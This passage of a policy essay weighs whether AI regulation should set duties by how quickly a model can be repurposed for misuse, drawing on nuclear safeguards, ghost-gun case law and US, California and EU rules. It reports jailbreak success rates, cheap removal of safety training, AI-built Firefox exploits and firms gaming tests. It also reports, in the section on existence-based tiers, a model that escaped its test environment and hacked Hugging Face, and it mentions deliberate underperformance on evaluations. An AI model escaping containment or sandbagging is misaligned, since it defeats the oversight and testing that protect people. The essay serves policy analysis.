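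The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to an answer in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), when it rejected a challenge to the 2022 rule from gun makers and hobbyists by seven votes to two. Before the rule, companies had begun selling kits of parts that buyers could assemble at home, often without background checks or serial numbers. Law enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

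The Court worked from one example, a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit before made a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public videos. The justices compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act expressly counts as a weapon. Starter guns, which normally fire blanks at sporting events, cannot fire bullets and are not designed to, so they can meet the definition only because someone can readily convert them. A person with no specialised knowledge can do that in less than an hour with everyday tools. The kit requires no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment, so it also counts as a weapon.

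A yardstick like this settles the easy cases without a numerical cutoff. A legislature could use this method for AI by naming a system that is plainly easy to misuse and putting in the same tier every system that takes no more time, skill or equipment to misuse. But the method is little help with a kit that takes a novice three hours, or one that takes 40 minutes with a rare tool. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the difficulty to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. It held only that the Act covers some kits and left the rest to later cases.

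Besides being easy to convert, the kit had to be a "weapon", meaning an instrument of combat, and the Court thought this was obvious from its purpose and even its name. An industrial tool falls outside the definition even if it fires a projectile with an explosive. A general-purpose AI model would probably not count as a weapon either, since its developer intends it for thousands of ordinary tasks. A readiness-based tier for AI would therefore have to do without the weapon requirement, which keeps the firearms rule narrow.

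### What made these schemes workable

Both schemes deal with objects that someone can count. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and manufacturers can engrave serial numbers on firearm frames. An inventory check would reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that nuclear transfers are also fairly conspicuous, because reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists have to cross borders. Once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading.

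The nuclear scheme also benefits from physical steps that are slow and well understood. If inspectors know how many centrifuges a plant has, how much each can do and what uranium is available, they can calculate the earliest date the plant could have enough material for a bomb. This gives a lower bound on breakout time, though only for plants that inspectors know about. Tests of AI safeguards cannot provide such a bound. Making a second bomb also takes another batch of material, whereas any number of people can use a universal jailbreak or an altered copy of a model once it exists.

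Firearms have less of this advantage. Completing a kit takes minutes, and no inspector checks on the buyer, so the law puts duties on the seller before the conversion can begin. A company that hosts an AI model can check its customers' identities and keep records, much as a licensed dealer does. No one is placed to do this when one person passes a downloaded model to another.

Inspection depends on legal rights that governments have granted. The IAEA can visit declared sites, ask to see suspicious ones and refer a refusal to the Security Council, which can authorise force. No international body has comparable rights over AI developers, and AI inspectors would deal mostly with companies rather than governments. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

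### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Prominent figures in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing the technology. Critics reply that AI is unsuited to such an agency. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only because its members control plutonium and enriched uranium that outsiders cannot easily get. AI has no equivalent material. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

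The same commentary argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes the end point of conversion harder to define for AI. "Useful help with a cyberattack" is a matter of degree, unlike the clear nuclear standard of "one significant quantity, in finished metal parts," so a regulator would have to choose a level of help before anyone could measure conversion time.

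Klyman and Piliero make a similar objection about the starting point. They see a hard line between civil and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing. With AI, they argue, the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The contrast is real, but they overstate it when they write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. Japan has reprocessed spent fuel under IAEA inspection, and the plutonium can go into new reactor fuel. If the line were as sharp as they suggest, inspectors could ban everything on the military side and would hardly need conversion times. The IAEA estimates them because a country can hold dangerous material for civil reasons, which is also the usual situation with AI.

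Defenders of the comparison mostly accept the differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not propose copying nuclear institutions. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe the new situation precisely. Others use nuclear failures as warnings, or cite the bold plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy to show that governments can take such ideas seriously. Hatz argues that the differences can be informative too, because it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

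This defence applies well to conversion time. A regulator can copy the IAEA's practice of stating its assumptions about the actor, the starting point and the finished product, even if AI has no material like uranium to control. The critics' objections apply mainly to plans to stop AI from spreading. An estimate of how quickly someone could misuse a system is still useful after the system has spread, though the estimated time may be very short.

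Some researchers in Hatz's review go further and look for something in AI that inspectors could count. Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements, argues that verifying AI treaties may be manageable if inspectors focus on chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Even Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can restrict who has the computing power to train leading models.

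AI Frontiers is less hopeful about chip controls but acknowledges that they give the country imposing them time before competitors catch up. The controls lengthen the time competitors need to develop a capability, but they do much less to slow down someone who already has access to a finished model.

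## The argument for readiness-based tiers, and the case for other triggers

The argument for basing tiers on repurposing time has five premises:

1. Defenders can prevent a misuse only in the interval before a system is usable for it.
2. Equally capable systems differ in the length of that interval.
3. Regulators can measure the interval before any duties attach.
4. The interval stays stable, or changes in ways that regulators can see.
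5. Defenders can act within it.

If all this is true, duties should depend on how long it takes to turn a system to dangerous uses. A system that someone can redirect in minutes would come with heavy duties from the start. An equally capable system that takes months to redirect could come with lighter ones, because there would still be time to intervene.

Whether regulators can measure the interval, and whether it stays stable, depends on how re-prompting, fine-tuning and changes of access affect particular systems. The other three premises concern what attackers and defenders can do, and each needs some qualification. "Defenders" here means developers, hosts and regulators as well as the organisations an attacker might target.

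### Steps that come after the model

Defenders can still prevent some misuse after a system becomes usable. Someone who has got a model to explain how to grow a virus still needs materials, equipment and practice, and each gives other people a chance to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two such measures against biological attack: screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and checking who the customers are. Both work no matter how quickly the attacker got past the model's safeguards.

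Repurposing time can be almost irrelevant when an attack also requires slow physical work. If the laboratory work takes 200 days, a safeguard that takes ten days to defeat lengthens the project by 5%, or not at all if the attacker sets up the laboratory during those ten days. The same safeguard would lengthen a two-day computer intrusion to twelve days. A tier based on repurposing time alone would treat both uses alike.

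People also rarely get all the help they need from a model at once. In laboratory studies by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), novices who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Someone who needs advice through months of laboratory work has to keep going back to the model, so a company that hosts it gets repeated chances to notice the misuse and close the account.

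The premise still holds in a weaker form, because a developer or host can prevent misuse by acting on a single system before it is usable for an attack. Afterwards, prevention depends more on DNA suppliers, hospitals, software companies and the police, each of which has to be ready separately. The time before a system becomes usable is therefore still worth protecting, especially for cyberattacks, but a regulator should compare it with the whole time an attacker needs to do harm.

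### Attackers who prepare in advance

An attacker may do most of the work long before anyone has a reason to look, and then need very little time to carry out the attack. An experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser in an offline test. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary runs and building a realistic test environment. Once the setup was ready, each successful attack on a new version of Firefox cost only about $1,000 in computing.

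The best reply is to copy the IAEA, which assumes that a country has already done everything it can without the nuclear material. An AI regulator could likewise measure the time from when an attacker gains access to a new system, and assume that the attacker has already finished any work possible before then. The resulting times are shorter, but a well-prepared attacker is less likely to beat them.

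Assuming that the attacker has prepared affects hosted and open-weight models differently, because only a host can change its safeguards and make some of that preparation useless. Most of today's open-weight models would probably fall into the fastest tier. For them, a readiness-based rule would work much like a rule covering every open-weight model above a certain capability.

### Whether equally capable systems differ

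There is good evidence that equally capable systems differ in how long they take to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude models in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, but never got past those on the Claude models. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Ament and colleagues report that they met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting GLM-5.3 when they used the model to build attacks.

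A stronger objection is that attackers can choose which system to use. If two systems are equally capable, but one takes months to redirect and the other takes minutes, an attacker will use the second. The public's exposure therefore depends mostly on whichever available system is quickest to repurpose. A long repurposing time protects people only until somebody offers the same capability with weaker safeguards.

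A company that knows which attacks a regulator will try may also block those and neglect similar ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards can be uneven even within one category of misuse, so that a system refuses some malicious requests and answers others directly. A company could score well on a test that happened to sample the requests its system refuses.

A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and testing again after release. Other triggers have similar problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that companies may keep their models just below a compute threshold, and that a trigger based on dangerous properties gives companies a reason not to look for those properties. The second warning also applies to repurposing time, because a company that finds a ten-minute jailbreak in its own system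 puts itself in a more heavily regulated tier. This is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. Still, a company that games a readiness test has to block at least the attacks in the test, while keeping a training run just under a compute limit may not make a model any harder to misuse.

### The adaptation buffer

Because any dangerous capability is likely to spread eventually, some researchers treat safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a system with any given capability has fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such system is well defended. Strong safeguards on the most capable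 and widely used systems can still delay misuse while governments and companies prepare.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner made a fuller case for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous amounts of computing power. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The ability may be extremely expensive when a developer first achieves it, but a couple of years later, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip.

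Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a fixed AI capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would be similarly invasive, and would fail. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that controlling who develops and receives AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommended also reducing the harm a capability causes at any given level of spread.

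Toner sees the buffer as time for practical work, such as helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Governments can lengthen it by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities better so that the work starts sooner. Toner also warns that if AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short to avoid a catastrophe.

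The adaptation buffer combines repurposing time with time to capability. Let d be the date on which defenders learn of a capability. For each system i that has it, let aᵢ be the date on which attackers gain access to the system and Tᵢ its repurposing time from that date. The length of the buffer is then

B = min over i of (aᵢ + Tᵢ) − d

Suppose that on day 0 a developer announces a new capability and offers it in a hosted system that takes 30 days to redirect. An equally capable open-weight model follows on day 150 and takes one day to redirect. The buffer is 30 days. If the developer improves its safeguards so that they last 100 days, the buffer grows to 100. But the open-weight model is ready for misuse on day 151, so safeguards that last 400 days give defenders no more time than safeguards that last 151.

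The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore limits how much time good safeguards can gain. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, released in August. The lag can be shorter on general measures of ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026.

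### Whether defenders can act in time

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders can use a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and restricted access to it. According to Just Security, the company gave the model to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations so they could look for flaws in critical software. It also offered them $100 million in usage credits. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had a comparable model. The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 ended it.

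*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares companies in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology companies that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Defenders found and fixed many more flaws without giving attackers more to exploit, though there is no sign that attackers did worse than before.

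The companies in the study were large American technology firms, which are better able to respond than most organizations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who contrasts a ransomware gang that changes tactics in a week with a hospital that can't adapt that quickly.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers find it. Mozilla publishes the code for its Firefox fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and someone who reads the code may be able to work out the flaw. In the experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox now ships weekly updates, which may be too slow. The same approach failed against Google's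 Chrome after similar spending, although the team doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

Defenders can do much more with several months than with several hours, which limits what a regulator can learn from repurposing time. A system that takes seven hours to jailbreak takes about 40 times as long as one that takes ten minutes, but neither gives a hospital time to rebuild its network. The extra hours help mainly if the host is watching, because it can notice a long series of failed attempts. A boundary between tiers is most useful when it matches some defender's response time. For example, if the host needs two hours to detect and stop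 an attack, a two-hour boundary separates the systems it can protect in time from those it can't.

As AISI points out, downloaded copies can run on private systems, so nobody else knows when someone removes the safeguards. Defenders then have no signal to respond to, however long the removal takes.

The trigger could come earlier, before the weights are released. Nobody can observe a private copy being changed, but a release is public and the developer knows its date in advance. A law could require notice before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, which would give defenders some time without their having to detect anything. Z.ai did a short version of this voluntarily. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it released the model's weights only after vetted security partners had evaluated them for two weeks. Advance notice doesn't help if someone steals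 the weights.

### The case for existence-based tiers

So the premise that defenders can act in time holds only for some defenders and some uses. An existence-based tier doesn't depend on that premise, because its duties apply as soon as a system reaches a certain size or capability. There are three good reasons to prefer this kind of tier.

Nobody can list every route to misuse. AISI's test of cyberattacks on a simulated company network shows how easily even careful builders miss one. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The newer of the two took a median of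 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

A mistake in the network's router also let the models bypass an intended stage of the attack. AISI had disabled their safeguards and there was no security team to respond, so the test is weak evidence of how they would do against a well-guarded company. It also tested network defences rather than safeguards on a model. But the same thing could happen to an AI system that regulators had put in a slow tier, because its tested resistance may reflect what attackers could do last year, and attackers can use new models to look for new routes.

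AISI notes that open release makes such mistakes permanent, because the developer can no longer improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toner also thinks new techniques could suddenly make already widely available models much better at hacking.

For an irreversible release, even a small chance that misuse is easier than tests suggest can be enough to justify an existence-based rule, which applies duties even when misuse looks slow. Suppose heavier duties would cost a developer $5 million, and there is a 2% chance that the tests are wrong and the model will cause $1 billion of damage that the duties would have prevented. The expected loss from putting the model in the lighter tier is $20 million, four times the cost of the duties. If the model is instead hosted, and the host can stop the misuse after a tenth of the damage, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the lighter tier is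 the better choice.

The last reason is that an AI system can cause harm without anyone redirecting it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model under test discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Repurposing time doesn't measure this kind of risk, so a system that would take years to repurpose for misuse could still be dangerous in this way. Such a model might also undermine the tests by deliberately underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can do this when told to, but when it reported on its 2025 testing it had found no sign of them doing so spontaneously.

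Toner's argument for adaptation explicitly excludes the risk of losing control of AI, because society has much more experience with criminals who get new tools than with machines more capable than people. Existence-based tiers suit that risk better, since it is likely to appear first in the most advanced systems, which still need a great deal of computing power. They suit misuse less well, because a threshold that catches the first model with a dangerous capability may miss a smaller model with the same capability two years later.

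Controls on who may have a capability can also be very burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. An existence-based duty to test a model or report incidents would be a far lighter burden.

### Two identical models

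Suppose a company trains a model and makes two copies of the weights. It puts one on an offline computer in a locked room and publishes the other for anyone to download. The copies are identical, so comparing how different rules treat them shows what each trigger leaves out.

| Trigger | The locked copy | The downloadable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same tier as the other copy | Same tier as the other copy |
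| Tested capability | Same tier as the other copy | Same tier as the other copy |
| Use | No duties until someone puts it to a regulated use | Duties for each person who puts it to a regulated use |
| Developer | The company has duties if it is large enough | The company has the same duties, but people who download the copy may have none |
| Repurposing time | Slow tier if the actor is an outsider; fast tier if the actor is an employee with a key | Fast tier for almost anyone |

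Only repurposing time distinguishes the locked copy from the public one, and only if the rule measures how long an outsider would need. An employee who can enter the room may be able to misuse the locked copy just as easily as the public one.

For about two weeks in August 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 without publishing its weights. Then it released them. The release did not change the model's training compute, abilities or developer, but Z.ai lost control of how people used and modified the model. The company had acknowledged that this would happen, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A readiness-based rule would be stricter with open models than with closed ones, but American policy has at times done the opposite. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but did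 not yet cover open ones.

The locked copy also shows a weakness in readiness-based tiers, because it is slow to misuse only while the company guards it. If the slow tier lifted the duty to guard the model, a company could qualify by guarding it and then stop. The duty to protect the weights therefore has to depend on the model's existence, or at least on its capability. The company's other duties can then depend on repurposing time.

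A use-based rule applies to a manager who uses a model to sort job applicants, whichever copy of the model it is, but it does little against criminals. It can also cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions such as hiring. Because a social network's algorithm determines who sees a job advertisement, an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job there.

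### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base frontier AI regulation on the company. Their example is a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Financial regulation often works this way. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of the rules depend on the type and size of the institution. Medicines are easier to regulate one product at a time because they don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

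Much of their argument is against compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers and performs better when given more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training compute when, for instance, a company uses one model to generate training data for another or restarts a failed training run from an earlier point. States could decide this differently, so that the same model was regulated in one state but not in another.

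A company-wide rule can also cover risks that can't be identified from the properties of any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. A risk could also come from using two of its models together, such as a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

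This approach handles the locked copy well because the company is already covered, so regulators can require it to protect the weights and to assess the risks before publishing them. The downloadable copy is harder because the people who download it may spend too little for a rule based on spending to reach them. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling as Toner describes, companies spending far less than $1 billion a year will also be able to build models as dangerous as today's best. The threshold would stay at the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend, but people could still misuse the older capabilities.

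Their proposal is compatible with some use of repurposing time. They argue that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model rather than on the model itself, and repurposing time depends on those systems and processes. But they think it unwise for a law's coverage to depend on a contested technical question. On that view, a company's spending would determine whether the law covers it, and how easily people could misuse each of its systems would affect only its duties under the law. A disputed test result could change those duties but could not exempt the company from the law.

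### Marginal risk

Neither a company's size nor its system's repurposing time measures marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds to what people could already do without it. Measuring that risk requires a baseline, such as an ordinary internet search. The UK AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison among non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

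The baseline changes when other developers release their models. If people can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help within minutes, a second one adds little risk, even though it can be repurposed just as quickly. The minimum in the formula for the adaptation buffer stays about the same. The first open-weight model with a new dangerous capability therefore deserves more scrutiny than the tenth.

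In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from a few weeks earlier that if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had become public in April, cyberattacks would have increased, but this would have looked more like an acceleration than a sudden jump in risk. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of major change. An exploit is also only one step in an attack, since someone who finds a flaw in Firefox still has to build a website that uses it and get people to visit. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert still largely holds the original view but is now "nervous about it".

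Open release can have marginal benefits as well. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, GLM-5.2. A tier based only on how quickly criminals could use a model would not account for the model's value to a company in that position.

The main problem with marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with the tools already available, and each new model cuts the remaining time by 10%. No single release looks important, but after ten of them the attack takes 35 hours. Caputo and colleagues similarly observe that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, while most discussion concerns individual companies' processes. A regulator could account for this accumulation by fixing the baseline at a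 particular date and comparing every later release with it, at least until defenders have caught up.

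## Legal wording that already refers to ease of modification, and a worked set of tiers

Parts of this argument already appear in legal texts. A 2023 US executive order covered models that someone could "easily" modify for dangerous tasks, and rules in California and the EU take some later changes to a model into account. None of these texts measures how long a change would take.

### Two American executive orders

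President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. They also had to perform very well, or be models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

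The sentence about safeguards covers suppressed capabilities. Under the order, a model that could explain how to make a weapon but was trained to refuse counted as if it had no such training. The "easily modified" wording can also cover a model that lacks the ability on release but could gain it with a little extra training.

This still isn't a readiness-based tier. The definition gave no time, budget or type of person by which to judge "easily". Firearms law has the same problem with "readily", but courts have had fifty years to interpret that word. Because the order disregarded safeguards, it put a hosted model that takes months to jailbreak in the same class as an equally capable open-weight model that takes minutes. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the meaning of "easily" was never settled.

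Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, has no wording about modification. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) leaves the National Security Agency to choose "covered frontier models" using a classified test. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Officials finalised the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know. The classified test may well measure models without their safeguards, or allow for later fine-tuning, but outsiders can't check.

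A regulator can more easily justify keeping its tests secret than keeping its thresholds secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observes that export-control rules have for decades published limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified, so companies could work out their own obligations. Readiness-based tiers could work the same way, with the regulator publishing the boundary as a number of hours and keeping the attacks it uses in testing secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* treats the secrecy as less of a problem, arguing that the science of testing is too young for there to be much to hide and that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start. That is a reason to keep test results private, but a developer still needs to know whether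 its model is covered.

### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024 that never became law, came closer to a readiness test. It would have offered developers a "limited duty exemption". In one draft, a developer could claim the exemption before training by giving reasonable assurance that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and "the possibility of posttraining modifications". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, those modifications included fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software.

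A developer seeking the exemption would therefore have had to consider what others could turn the model into. The draft's test covered whether modification could produce the capability, but not how long that would take. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), passed a year later, dropped this approach. It counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a frontier model. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on further training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold.

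This stops a developer from staying under the threshold by training a model in instalments. It does little about someone else who downloads the finished model and modifies it, because a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold in training the model. Someone who removes the model's refusals over a weekend uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

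SB 53 has two other provisions on modification, and both are narrow. A "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, but each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a reportable incident if it results in death or injury. That provision seems hard to apply to an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone modify it.

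### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models deal more directly with changes made by people other than the original developer. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

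Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. Anyone who exceeds the threshold that applies when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for that tier.

The Commission chose a fraction because training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so a single fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to decide when somebody has, in effect, made a new model. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the fractional threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

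Under the guidelines, a developer also cannot get its model out of the systemic-risk tier by citing existing or planned safeguards, because the European Commission counts safeguards as part of meeting the tier's duties.

Below that tier, developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, on the grounds that openness already provides transparency.

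### Whether compute tracks ease of misuse

California and the EU both use compute to decide which modifications matter, but compute is a poor guide to how easily someone can misuse a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $200 buys 100 hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU's smaller fixed threshold for modifiers is about 230 times higher, and the one for systemic-risk models is about 23,000 times higher. A modification can therefore reverse how a model responds to dangerous requests while using far too little compute to meet either threshold.

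The compute used to train the original model is slightly more informative. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect direct misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. If so, an ordinary person would take longer to misuse a bigger model, at least until somebody publishes an altered copy or rents out access to one.

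But Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so an attacker tends to gain more by removing them from a model trained with more compute. In a readiness-based scheme, compute could serve at most as a rough guide to how much damage a redirected model could do. Even then, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would use compute only to set a minimum tier, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

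### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed published attempt to adjust thresholds for ease of misuse is a November 2026 framework by Z.ai, a company that releases open-weight models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues take their "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, then consider how close to those lines an open-weight model may safely come.

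They argue that an open-weight model has to stop at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A host can limit some of the risk through its control over customers, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. A capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may therefore be unacceptable in an open-weight one, so developers should set a lower threshold for further evaluation. The framework uses four dimensions to judge how much lower.

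| Dimension | What it covers | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model's own faults | More people can modify the model, and their changes are harder to predict |
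| Enabling capability | What the model can do without additional safeguards | The developer should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders get the model too, which may strengthen resilience |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed the resilience of the society that receives it. Whether the same weights are acceptable could therefore change from year to year, depending, for example, on how well DNA suppliers screen their orders.

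The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model or letting only approved users download it. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

This framework contains most of what a readiness-based tier needs. It considers actors with different skills and resources, its green zone depends on what the model becomes after modification, and its idea of resilience overlaps with response time. But it lacks numbers. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

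Companies such as Z.ai, which have a commercial interest in the answer, would also make the judgement. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, even though that release ended with the publication of weights whose safeguards had proved easy to defeat.

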